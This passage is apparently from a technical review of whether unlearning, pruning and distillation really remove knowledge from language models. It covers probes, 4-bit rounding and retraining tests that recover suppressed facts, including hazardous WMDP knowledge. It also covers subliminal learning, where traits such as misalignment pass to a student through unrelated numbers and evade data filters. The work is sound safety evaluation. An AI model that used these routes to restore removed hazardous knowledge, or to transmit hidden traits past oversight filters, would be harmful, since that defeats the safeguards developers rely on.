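A model's final step turns its last internal signal, a list of numbers, into a score for each word and then into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give 67%, 24% and 9%, and so do 7, 6 and 5. If the signal represents an answer only along a direction that raises or lowers all the scores equally, the answer doesn't affect the output, but someone who reads the signal can still recover it.

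Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, put a bound on what the output can reveal:

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

Here S is the answer, Z is the next word the model produces, and C is the text so far. For a given answer, μ is the signal's average position along the chosen direction, and Var(μ) is how much μ varies across answers. The number ε measures how unevenly a step in that direction changes the word scores. If ε is zero, the output reveals nothing about the answer. How much the signal reveals depends on the earlier layers and can be arbitrarily large. The proof shows that this kind of suppression is possible, but experiments have to show whether it happens in practice.

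Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for suppressed knowledge by giving each layer a new final step, called a probe, and training it to produce answers from that layer's signals. They trained the probes on 80% of the forget set and tested them on the rest. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, Llama 2 7B answered 2004 after unlearning with NPO, but a probe on a layer near the end gave the correct year, 2005. Across invented authors, news articles and hazardous biology, probes generally recovered more knowledge than appeared in the models' own answers.

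How much suppressed knowledge a probe recovers depends heavily on the type of probe. RMU, which scrambles a model's internal signals on dangerous topics, had looked robust to simple multiple-choice probes. When Reisizadeh and colleagues used probes that write out an answer, RMU leaked more than methods that had looked worse on the multiple-choice test. A probe that finds nothing may therefore just be too weak. Even a perfect probe reads only the signals that a particular prompt produces, so it can miss facts stored in the weights that the prompt does not bring up.

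A successful probe is strong evidence that a model still has the knowledge when the answer is hard to guess and the training questions don't give it away. The invented authors in TOFU only partly meet this condition. Each has 20 questions, so a random split can put questions about the same author in both the training and test sets. Running the same probes on a model that had never learned about these authors would show how much can be inferred without that knowledge.

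### Rounding the weights

Users often round a model's weights to save memory. At 4 bits, each weight in a group can take only 16 values. Suppose these values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.33. Rounding turns both into 0.3, so the effect of unlearning on that weight disappears. Unlearning methods designed to protect a model's other abilities tend to make many small changes like this. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported that models treated with such methods kept an average of 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits.

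Rounding adds no information about the forgotten subject, so any facts that return must have been in the weights. If none return, they may still be there, because unlearning may have changed the weights by more than the rounding step. The test is also of little use for pruning, because rounding normally leaves a deleted weight at zero whether or not the fact survives elsewhere in the model.

### When training supplies the answers

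Fine-tuning can reverse much larger changes, but its results are easy to misread. Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned treated models briefly on a small part of the forget set, then measured how closely the models' continuations of news articles in that set matched the originals:

| Method | Match after unlearning (0 to 100) | Match after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SAM, a version of NPO designed to resist relearning | 0.0 | 41.3 |
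| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 22.5 | 73.2 |
| PARS, their own method | 0.9 | 26.8 |

The score was 56.3 before unlearning. After fine-tuning, two of the treated models scored well above that, so fine-tuning must have done more than restore what they had lost. Some of the increase probably reflects new memorisation, since the fine-tuning articles came from the forget set. PARS, which trains a model to defeat probes on several layers, resisted fine-tuning best. Its score afterwards was 35% lower than SAM's, a smaller advantage than the 61% claimed in the paper's text.

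### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids this problem. They take a collection of independent facts, so that knowing all but one gives no practical help in guessing the last. They split the collection at random into two parts, T and V, and apply an unlearning method to both. Then they retrain the model on T alone and measure its accuracy on V.

Suppose V includes the year the World Health Organization was founded, and T includes the years of other events. Retraining on T can teach the model the format of the questions and make it more willing to answer them, but it cannot teach the model that the answer is 1948. If the retrained model gets this and many other years in V right, they must have been in its weights before retraining. Under the earlier definition, high accuracy on V means the mutual information is high.

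Retraining a model on some of the suppressed facts can recover the rest because most methods suppress facts in some shared way. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes a possible mechanism, in which unlearning creates "spurious unlearning neurons" that block the target knowledge but leave it intact. Retraining that weakens these neurons for one set of facts would also bring back others.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three collections of facts learned in pretraining. The first covered the years of major events in the twentieth century. The second came from MMLU, with T and V drawn from different subject areas. For the third, Deeb and Roger took the hazardous-knowledge test WMDP and removed overlapping questions and questions that tested skills. Each collection had 628 facts in T and 157 in V.

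They tried three unlearning methods: gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They applied these to plain sentences but retrained and tested on multiple-choice questions, because a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. The first two clearly lowered accuracy on the target facts, while training on wrong answers had less effect.

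The result of the test is a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T)

Both models receive the same retraining, because practice with the question format can help the original model too. Suppose the original model scores 80% on V after retraining and the unlearned model scores 72%. The recovery rate is 0.72/0.80, or 90%. If the facts were gone, the unlearned model would still get 25% of the answers right by guessing, for a recovery rate of 31%. The formula therefore overstates recovery a little. Subtracting the 25% from both scores gives 0.47/0.55, or 85%.

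For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the collection of years until accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, retraining still restored much of the accuracy on the target facts. These results are the clearest evidence that common unlearning methods mostly suppress facts, because the experiments tested ordinary knowledge in a capable model and the retraining could hardly have supplied the answers.

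### Checking the test itself

A recovery test is more convincing if it works on knowledge that is known to be present. Deeb and Roger created such a case by teaching a model random names and birth years, changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birth years by changing only the second half. The unlearned birth years had to remain in the frozen weights, but accuracy on them fell to 35%, compared with 82% on the others. Retraining on part of the unlearned set quickly raised accuracy on the rest of that set to 83%.

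The result also depends on the fine-tuning settings. Fine-tuning at some learning rates failed to recover knowledge suppressed by RepNoise, a method designed to make a model resist fine-tuning. After a wider search, Deeb and Roger reached the same accuracy as by fine-tuning the original model. A negative result from one or two training runs may therefore mean only that the tester chose the wrong settings.

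The test can also miss facts that are still in the model. If a method suppressed each fact differently, perhaps in different layers, undoing the suppression of T might not restore V. Accuracy on V would then be low, as it would be if the facts had been removed.

### Facts added by fine-tuning

The random birthdays gave a different result when Deeb and Roger used the unlearning methods in the ordinary way, without freezing layers. Retraining still recovered most of the birth years in V after RMU, but it recovered less than 35% after the other two methods, which is close to what guessing would give. As a check, they took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and retrained it on those in T. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%.

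Fine-tuning may make relatively superficial changes, which unlearning can easily reverse. If so, experiments that first teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them, such as TOFU, K-Bench and the resurfacing test in LACUNA, will make unlearning look more reliable than it is. However, the evidence comes from only one collection of fine-tuned facts. Besides being learned at a different time from historical dates, random birthdays have no connection to anything else the model knows, which may also make them easier to remove.

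This bias makes the failures in K-Bench more striking, because the unlearning methods did poorly at removing even facts that should have been relatively easy to remove. It is also a reason to put less trust in successes on invented facts.

### How pruned networks recover

*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) is the most direct study of recovery after pruning. The researchers trained three small models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently each one responded to place names and to other words, deleted the top half, and retrained the model on the same task.

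In DistilBERT, pruning lowered the F1 score from 0.937 to 0.034. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed names and false alarms. Retraining for two passes through the training data raised the score to 0.915, and eight passes raised it to 0.928. Before pruning, the neurons that responded most to place names were mainly in later layers. After retraining, neurons in earlier layers had taken over much of this role. Many of them had originally responded to related concepts and now responded to a mixture of those concepts and place names.

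Lo and colleagues compared the meanings of the words that most activated a neuron before and after retraining to judge whether its old and new roles were related. They think neurons with related roles were primed to take on the deleted concept. Some of the concept's apparent move to earlier layers may come from the measure, which ranks each neuron against the others in the same model. When the top neurons in later layers disappear, those in earlier layers rise in the ranking even if they haven't changed.

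The experiment is good evidence that a pruned network can rebuild an ability quickly, but weak evidence that the ability survived the pruning. The retraining data contained labelled place names, so retraining taught the model the task again. The pruning was also very extensive and not clearly specific to place names. In DistilGPT2, deleting a random half of the neurons lowered F1 from 0.443 to 0.219, a larger drop than deleting the neurons associated with place names. The model recovered more slowly after random deletion, reaching 0.330 after two passes, but it slightly exceeded its original score after eight, so a network can evidently relearn this task even when the deleted neurons are chosen at random.

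In self-repair, other parts of a network compensate for a deleted part as soon as the model runs, without any retraining. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues switched off one attention layer in a language model and found that another layer compensated, which they called the Hydra effect. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, so a network can develop it without having parts disabled during training. The three connections that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 behaved similarly.

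If a fact disappears from a pruned model's answers, self-repair has already failed to restore it. If the fact then returns only after fine-tuning, the training must have either created a new way to retrieve stored information or taught the fact again.

### How far unlearning moves the weights

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied why some treated models resist relearning better than others. They used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch for comparison. In one experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, chosen because a classifier can recognise typical ones without having seen them in training.

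After unlearning, accuracy on these pictures was about 50%, roughly the same as for a classifier that had never trained on them. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of classifier on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for several unlearning methods but stayed near 50% for the classifier that had never trained on them. This fine-tuning evidently did not teach classifiers to recognize the forgotten pictures, so the unlearned classifiers must have kept information about them. Recovery was somewhat weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned on pictures the model had never seen instead of the retain set.

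The methods most vulnerable to this test had changed the weights least. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the change by the straight-line distance between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θ₁, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. They also tested models along the line between the two:

θ(a) = (1 − a)θ₀ + aθ₁, for a between 0 and 1

For the vulnerable methods, every model along this line performed well, but for a classifier retrained from scratch, performance collapsed partway along. This suggests that the vulnerable methods left the model in the same region of good solutions as the original, where a little training could recover the suppressed knowledge.

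The researchers then moved the weights further from their original values, either by adding random noise and repairing the damage with more training, or by rewarding that distance during unlearning. Both approaches made the classifiers much harder to restore, but the most resistant classifiers were also the least accurate on new pictures.

If language models behave the same way, small targeted cuts should be easy to reverse. This fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that models pruned with B-TAP, which had lost only a tiny share of their weights, gave harmful answers again after fine-tuning. But the distance between the original and altered weights is only a rough guide. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, can greatly change the list of weights without changing what the network computes, so a large distance cannot prove that information is gone.

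### What fast relearning means

Fast relearning, which many researchers treat as a sign that knowledge survived, may instead happen because a capable model is good at learning the subject. A model that knows a lot of chemistry will pick up a missing reaction faster than one that knows none, even if the reaction has left no trace in its weights. Removal might also leave a recognisable gap in related knowledge, which a few examples would be enough to fill. Deeb and Roger point out that the number of training steps is hard to interpret without a baseline, because nobody can say in advance how many steps would indicate hidden knowledge.

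Some tests measure recovery with independent facts. General aptitude for history may help a model learn a date it is given, but it won't supply an exact date that the test's training data never mentions. The model can produce that date only if its remaining weights still contain it. This approach works well for dates and phone numbers, but not for skills.

The other reply is to give the same training to an oracle model that has similar general abilities but was never trained on the target knowledge. If the treated model relearns faster, general aptitude is a less likely explanation. Siddiqui and colleagues made this comparison with classifiers, and only the treated ones recovered accuracy on the missing pictures. The comparison can cover skills as well as facts, but it requires another training run, which is rarely affordable for a large language model. Slow relearning is also ambiguous,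 because methods such as RepNoise can make training harder without removing any knowledge.

### The missing test on a pruned model

No one appears to have published a T/V test on a pruned language model. The fine-tuning experiments by Bayazit et al. and Orgad et al. come closest, but neither tested independent facts. Siddiqui et al. deleted 20% of the weights as one of their baselines, but they chose the weights at random instead of targeting particular knowledge, and their models were image classifiers.

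Researchers could run the test with existing tools by pruning a model to suppress a few hundred independent facts, retraining it on most of them, and testing whether it recovers the rest. In one version, they would hold the deleted weights at zero, so any fact recovered without retraining on it must have survived in the remaining weights. In another, they would let every weight change, as an attacker with access to the weights could.

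A suitable pruned model is hard to get. Learned masks have worked on sets of 11 to 40 related facts, and holding back a fifth of such a set would put only two to eight facts in the held-out set V, so testers would have to combine results from many masks. Pruning hundreds of facts at once might damage the model too much for the test to be useful, as Orgad and colleagues' attempt to suppress trivia suggests.

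If facts in V returned while the deleted weights stayed at zero, that would prove pruning had left them in the model. A failure to recover them would be harder to interpret for pruning than for the methods Deeb and Roger tested, because a learned mask may remove enough weights to block each fact separately. Retraining on T could then restore access to the facts in T but not to those in V.

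## Experiments on what passes from a large model to a small one

Pruning and unlearning start from weights that already hold the target knowledge, so traces of it are hard to rule out. A distilled student that does not already hold a fact can learn it only from the teacher's outputs or the training text. How much knowledge transfers depends on the kind of output, the loss, the prompts and the size of the student.

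### One word of training with a teacher

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean set out the standard form of distillation in 2015. It usually divides the model's score for each word, z, by a number called the temperature, T, before turning the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At a temperature of 1, these are the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature flattens them, which makes the differences between unlikely words easier to learn from. Suppose the vocabulary had four words and the prompt was "A cafe is a":

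| Word | Teacher's score | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student, T = 2 | Student minus teacher, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| restaurant | 5 | 0.842 | 0.61 | 0.40 | −0.21 |
| bar | 3 | 0.114 | 0.22 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| building | 2 | 0.042 | 0.14 | 0.20 | +0.06 |
| vehicle | −1 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.20 | +0.17 |

The usual loss is the KL divergence between the two distributions, multiplied by T² because a high temperature shrinks the updates:

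L = T² Σ P_teacher(i) ln(P_teacher(i) / P_student(i))

Here the divergence is 0.17 and the loss is 0.69. The last column gives the direction of the update. Training raises the student's score for "restaurant", barely changes its score for "bar", and lowers its score for "vehicle" much more than its score for "building".

Ordinary training on the sentence "A cafe is a restaurant" would lower the probabilities of the three other words equally, because it treats them all as simply wrong. From the teacher's near misses, the student learns that a cafe is much more like a bar than like a vehicle, even if no sentence in the training text says so. This extra information makes distillation efficient, but it also means that distillation can pass on things that nobody put in the text.

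### Who writes the text, and which way the divergence runs

In soft distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word in existing text. In hard distillation, the teacher writes the text and the student learns to predict it, as in ordinary training. Hard distillation works even when a company sells access to a model but hides its probabilities. In *on-policy distillation*, which has become common in the last stages of training, the student writes the text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The student then gets corrections for its own mistakes, which would rarely appear in the teacher's answers.

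Forward KL, the formula above, weights each word by the teacher's probability. The loss can also be reverse KL, which swaps the two models and so weights each word by the student's probability.

The difference matters most for facts the student doesn't know. Suppose a teacher gives 1948 a probability of 0.90 as the year the World Health Organization was founded and gives two other years 0.05 each. The student gives 1948 only 0.01 and splits the rest equally. At a temperature of 1, forward KL pushes up the student's score for 1948 by an amount proportional to 0.90 − 0.01, or 0.89. Under reverse KL, the gradient for a word's score is

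P_student × (ln(P_student / P_teacher) − D)

where D is the total reverse divergence, here 2.22. For 1948 this gives a push of 0.067, about a thirteenth as strong. The student is badly wrong by either measure, but reverse KL multiplies the push by the probability the student already gives to the right answer. A student that has hardly any idea of the answer therefore learns it slowly.

### Facts and reasoning skill

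Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, tested this with 25 "facts" that nobody could guess, each a random table that turned every pair of digits into another digit. Each question contained two four-digit numbers, and the model had to give the four results from one table. The students first learned 20 of the tables and how to apply them one after another. One teacher then learned the other five tables, and another learned to solve branching calculations, in which a model must keep one result while it works out a second.

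The researchers used on-policy distillation with reverse KL on four models with 0.6 to 7 billion weights. Students of the second teacher solved 79.1% of branching calculations with shapes they had never met, compared with 0.7% for students whose teacher had no extra skill. Students of the first teacher answered only 13.1% of questions about the five new tables, even though the distillation prompts had used those tables. Changing the direction of the divergence made a large difference:

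| Correct answers on new tables (%) | Reverse KL, student's text | Forward KL, student's text | Forward KL, teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11.0 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 33.0 | 94.1 | 93.0 |

So the facts transferred much better under forward KL, and who had written the text made little difference. The scores for reverse KL also understate how much transferred, so "Not new knowledge" is too strong a title for that result. An answer counted only if all four digits were right. If errors were independent, a score of 11% would mean that about 58% of the digits were correct, compared with 10% from guessing. In one failed step that Tang and Yang print, the student wrote 0135 instead of 8135.

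A test on real facts gave a starker result. Tang and Yang trained a teacher on 809 questions about events of 2026, which it then answered with 84.6% accuracy. The student practised on the same questions with the teacher's corrections, but its accuracy fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. A teacher trained on competition mathematics raised another student from 17.4% to 23.9%, but this was a gain of only 13 problems on a 201-problem test. Tang and Yang didn't repeat the test on real facts with forward KL, so it is uncertain how much that would help. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the distinction for these tasks but warns against treating it as a general ranking of the two divergences.

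Forward KL does not always favour facts either. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) compared soft distillation with ordinary training on the same text, using a student with 1 billion weights. When the student started from random weights, moderate distillation with forward KL improved both reasoning and recall of facts. When the student had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, distillation improved reasoning but slowed the learning of facts. With a 7-billion-weight teacher, accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 57.8% after forward KL and 40.4% after ordinary training, while accuracy on trivia was 53.9% after forward KL and 56.7% after ordinary training.

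He and colleagues trace this to the teacher's uncertainty. They sorted trivia questions into five groups by how widely the teacher spread its probabilities over possible answers. By the end of its first stage of training, the student knew 67% of the facts in the group where the teacher was most certain and 5% where it was least certain. Most of the facts the student still had to learn were therefore ones the teacher was least able to teach. For the least certain group, the push towards the right answer was about half as strong as in ordinary training. The teacher's probabilities made up half of the loss in that calculation, so they must have added almost nothing to the push.

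### Text memorised word for word

Verbatim text is a harder test of transfer than a fact, because the student has to get every word right. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a Pythia teacher with 12 billion weights on a million passages of web text. They trained one Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights on the same passages in the ordinary way and another by soft distillation. A passage counted as memorised if the model, given its first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. They repeated the experiment with two other families of models:

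| Passages memorised (%) | Small model, distilled | Small model, ordinary training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 3.45 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 8.90 |

The distilled students memorised less than half as much as models of the same size with ordinary training, and they predicted new text better. Of the 1,955 passages that the Pythia teacher had memorised and the ordinary small model had not, the distilled student memorised 18. Nearly all of the passages the student memorised overall were easy ones that compress well and that the other two models had memorised too. Borkar and colleagues think ordinary training forces a small model to give high probability to passages it cannot predict well, whereas distillation lets its predictions stay uncertain.

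Hard distillation gave the same overall rate of 0.07%, but that student inherited 50 of the passages that only the teacher had memorised. The results were worse for translation models. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained students on a teacher's translations instead of the human ones. The students reproduced 3.4% more of the human translations exactly than models trained directly on those translations, even though the teacher's output contained only about 18% of them. They also had a 57% higher rate of a more worrying kind of memorisation, in which a model produces the complete translation from at most three-quarters of the source sentence.

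The two studies differ in task, model type and measure, so no single cause explains their disagreement. One plausible factor is that the teacher's translations are more uniform than human ones, which makes any memorised phrase among them easier to learn.

### Facts the student was never shown

In all these experiments the student saw the relevant text or questions. Borkar and colleagues tested whether a student still picks up memorised passages from its teacher when they are left out of the distillation data. They removed the 706 passages that the Pythia student had memorised and distilled a new student from the same teacher on the rest. The new student memorised four passages, none of them among the 706. The teacher could still recite most of the removed passages, but the new student evidently did not learn them from the teacher's probabilities on other web text.

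*Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) showed that a teacher's probabilities on some examples can reveal what it memorised about others. The simplest case is a teacher that chooses between two labels using a weighted sum of 1,600 inputs. Each exact score gives the student one equation in the 1,600 unknown weights, whereas a plain label reveals only whether the sum was positive or negative. With 1,600 independent equations, the student can solve for every weight and will then agree with the teacher on every input, including examples it never saw.

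Similar leakage occurs in small neural networks. In one experiment, a single-layer transformer memorised 3,830 sums in modular (clock-style) arithmetic, and its training was stopped before it learned the general rule. Student models were then trained on its probabilities for some of these sums at a temperature of 10. They did better on the memorised sums left out of their training than on sums the teacher had never learned, and with enough examples they got all the left-out memorised sums right. At a temperature of 0.1, where the probabilities are close to plain labels, the students' results no longer depended on which teacher they had.

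Raising the temperature had the opposite effect on the Pythia student, making it memorise less. The experiments measure different things. The Pythia student was trained on the passages themselves, and softer targets lowered the probability it gave to the exact words. The arithmetic student was not trained on the held-back sums and needed fine differences between small probabilities to solve them.

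A student can reconstruct a teacher this way only if it has enough capacity and the teacher outputs it trains on cover the teacher's behaviour well. A model with 1.4 billion weights cannot copy everything that one with 12 billion computes. In large language models, a specific fact is therefore unlikely to pass from teacher to student unless the training includes text or prompts where that fact affects the teacher's output. The leakage result shows that there can be exceptions, especially when teacher and student are the same size.

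### How much a small student can take in

A student model's size limits how many facts it can memorise. Behrens and Zdeborová cite earlier work in which the number of weights a model needs grows in proportion to the number of facts it memorises. A larger teacher doesn't remove this limit, and the student can even learn less from it. In He and colleagues' experiments, the student generally learned more from the teacher with 7 billion weights than from the one with 13 billion.

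For reasoning, size seems to determine which of the teacher's solutions a student can follow. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, audited Qwen3 students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. They took 1,000 correct solutions to mathematics problems, showed each student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a solution, and checked whether it could finish. They also measured how far the updates from ordinary training and from reverse KL pointed in different directions, using a teacher with 8 billion weights for all three students. The "conflict gap" below is how much larger this disagreement was on solutions the smallest student found hard than on those it found easy:

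| Student | Solutions finished correctly (%) | Easy minus hard solutions (points) | Conflict gap, 8B teacher | Gain from distillation, mathematics (points) | Gain from distillation, code (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 71.0 | 46.0 | 0.993 | 4.30 | 3.66 |
| 1.7B | 85.5 | 25.8 | 0.712 | 2.58 | 2.44 |
| 4B | 91.9 | 14.4 | 0.233 | 0.00 | 1.83 |

Li and colleagues conclude that matching a teacher's probabilities helps most when a student is too small to follow many correct solutions. The trend is plausible, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. In the last two columns, the gains come from using a teacher one size larger than each student, so the teacher changes along with the student. The code test has 164 problems, and the gains amount to six, four and three problems. The smallest student's results also determined which solutions counted as hard, so some of the narrowing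 between easy and hard solutions would appear by chance with any other student.

A student can also match its teacher's test score and still lack much of what the teacher could do. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, describes distillation as a lossy projection. A projection keeps some dimensions of an object and drops others, as a shadow keeps an outline and drops the depth. Training matches the student to the teacher on certain outputs for certain inputs. Outside those, nothing requires the two to agree. If c is an ability that the main score doesn't measure, the loss is

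Δ_c(T, S) = average over x of d_c(φ_c(T, x), φ_c(S, x))

where x ranges over inputs on which the ability matters, φ_c is some measurable sign of it, and d_c is the difference between teacher T and student S. This loss can be large even when the two have the same main score. Wang cites a study of code models in which accuracy tests missed behavioural differences of up to 62% between students and teachers.

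Wang proposes that developers publish a Distillation Loss Statement with each student. It would name the intended use, the abilities that matter for that use beyond the main score, the tests of those abilities, the losses found, and the reasons for accepting them. The argument is about reliability, but it applies equally to unwanted knowledge. A good benchmark score gives no assurance that a student kept a useful skill, and it gives none that the student lost a dangerous one. (Commercial small models, which a later section covers, rarely come with tests of either kind.)

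### Choosing what to pass on

Developers can make transfer selective in several ways, most directly by leaving out text. Before training a student, Borkar and colleagues could predict which passages it would memorise, using only how well a passage compresses and how well the teacher predicts it. In a test where a quarter of the passages were memorised, the predictor found all of them, and 0.6% of the passages it flagged were false alarms. Memorised passages are very rare in the full set of a million, where wrongly flagging unmemorised passages at the same rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms. Discarding these would still remove only 0.2% of the data.

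Another option is to choose a specialised teacher. Tang and Yang's specialised teachers mostly passed on only their own speciality. Students of the teacher that could solve branching calculations learned nothing about the five new tables, because that teacher didn't know them either. Students of the teacher that knew the tables did not learn to solve branching calculations. The weight changes for the facts and for the skill also pointed in almost unrelated directions, though one would expect that by default in a space with so many dimensions.

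Developers can also choose word by word when to train the small model on the teacher's probabilities. Switch Distillation, a method from He and colleagues, does this for the 20% of words on which the teacher is most certain and trains on the original text for the rest. Compared with ordinary training, it raised average reasoning accuracy from 26.1% to 44.7% and lowered recall of facts only from 30.3% to 29.3%. Selecting by subject instead, with the teacher used only for text from mathematics and instruction-following collections, gave a reasoning score 7.2 points lower than Switch Distillation.

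Dankers and Raunak tried changing the teacher instead. They briefly fine-tuned it on translations it already produced well and confidently, then had it generate the students' training data. The students' rate of memorising from partial sentences fell by 24% on average, but the result varied so much between languages that the reduction is uncertain. A later section covers a further step, which is to suppress the target knowledge in the teacher before distilling it.

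All of these methods assume that a developer can tell from the text, or from the teacher's training, what a student will learn.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found an exception to that assumption, which they called *subliminal learning*. They gave a teacher model a trait and had it generate data unrelated to that trait. A student model trained on the data acquired the trait anyway. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

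Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main experiment with open models. They told the teacher in its instructions that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time, then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They kept only answers made up of numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of these answers without the instruction about the animal. They then asked the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

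Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, and in up to 50.4% after training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Preferences for some animals, such as dolphins, did not transfer at all. Other experiments have passed on traits through code and step-by-step mathematics, and Cloud and colleagues transmitted misalignment, a general tendency to give harmful or hostile answers. Filtering the data for references to the trait does not prevent the transfer, because the data contain none.

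The effect is fragile, however. The 50.4% came from a student that had the standard system prompt, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", in both training and testing. Without that prompt in testing, wolves appeared in only 12.9% of answers. The effect also grew stronger and then weaker as Nief and colleagues increased the size of the small LoRA matrices they trained, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. They conclude that it is an artefact of LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo later produced it in a small Pythia model by training all the weights (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026), so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

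Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give the clearest account of what the student learns, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling a model that it loves cats shifts its internal signals by roughly the same list of values, called a steering vector, on every prompt. Adding this vector to a model without the instruction produced much the same behaviour. A student trained on the teacher's numbers learned a shift in nearly the same direction, but almost none of the preference reached the student when the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers. The vector slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, and the easiest way for the student to match those choices is to reproduce the vector, and with it the preference for cats. Preferences for animals whose vectors had no effect on the model's answers did not transfer.

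Student models usually copy only part of their teachers' shift. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that 30 students moved an average of 26% of the way along their teachers' directions.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem, which a model with only two weights can illustrate. The model multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. Teacher and student start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's by 0.3 and 0.1. When both receive the unrelated inputs 1 and −2, the teacher's output exceeds the student's by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. To close this gap, gradient descent moves the student's weights in proportion to 0.1 × (1, −2), or (0.1, −0.2).

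The second weight has moved the wrong way. But multiplying the student's step by the teacher's change, entry by entry, and adding up gives 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is positive. This always happens. If δ is the teacher's small change and J describes how the outputs respond to the weights, the student's step is proportional to JᵀJδ, and

δ · JᵀJδ = |Jδ|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the first step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. It moves the student closer whenever the teacher's change affects the outputs. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this result covers only a single step near the shared starting point and does not guarantee that a long training run will keep moving the student closer.

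The argument fails if the student and teacher start from different weights. The student's outputs then depend on its weights differently from the teacher's, and most of the difference between the two models is unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues found no reliable transfer between models with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are required because the odd distribution of numbers maps back to the same preference only in a student with the same internal structure.

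Tang and colleagues tested this more systematically, using small models for which they could vary the starting weights and the order of the training data separately. They trained students on a biased teacher's numbers under many settings and counted those that favoured the animal more than every control student, trained on numbers from an unbiased model:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median rise among those students (points) |
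|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18 | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models was far more common than expected by chance, so shared starting weights are not necessary, though they make the effect far stronger. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to follow long training that damaged the student's language ability.

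This may be partly because some of the signal is simple. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then trained students on random numbers drawn at those frequencies, with no pattern in their order. The students kept 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5 to 36% in OLMo. Earlier experiments on larger models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. A different model might also respond to a teacher using some numbers more often.

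On-policy distillation passed preferences between different models more readily, in 26 of 30 pairs, but the signal was less hidden because the teacher's next-word probabilities still included animal names even though the text did not. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from the loss, transfer dropped sharply, and it almost disappeared between two sizes of Pythia. Filtering only the text in soft distillation therefore leaves an obvious way for preferences to reach the student.

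### Finding a hidden trait from changes to the weights

Most defences require knowing the trait in advance, and someone who knew it could simply test for it. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, October 2026) introduced STIFLE, a method that searches the student's weights for an unknown trait. It assumes that a trait affects everything a teacher writes, while the skills the teacher uses vary by task.

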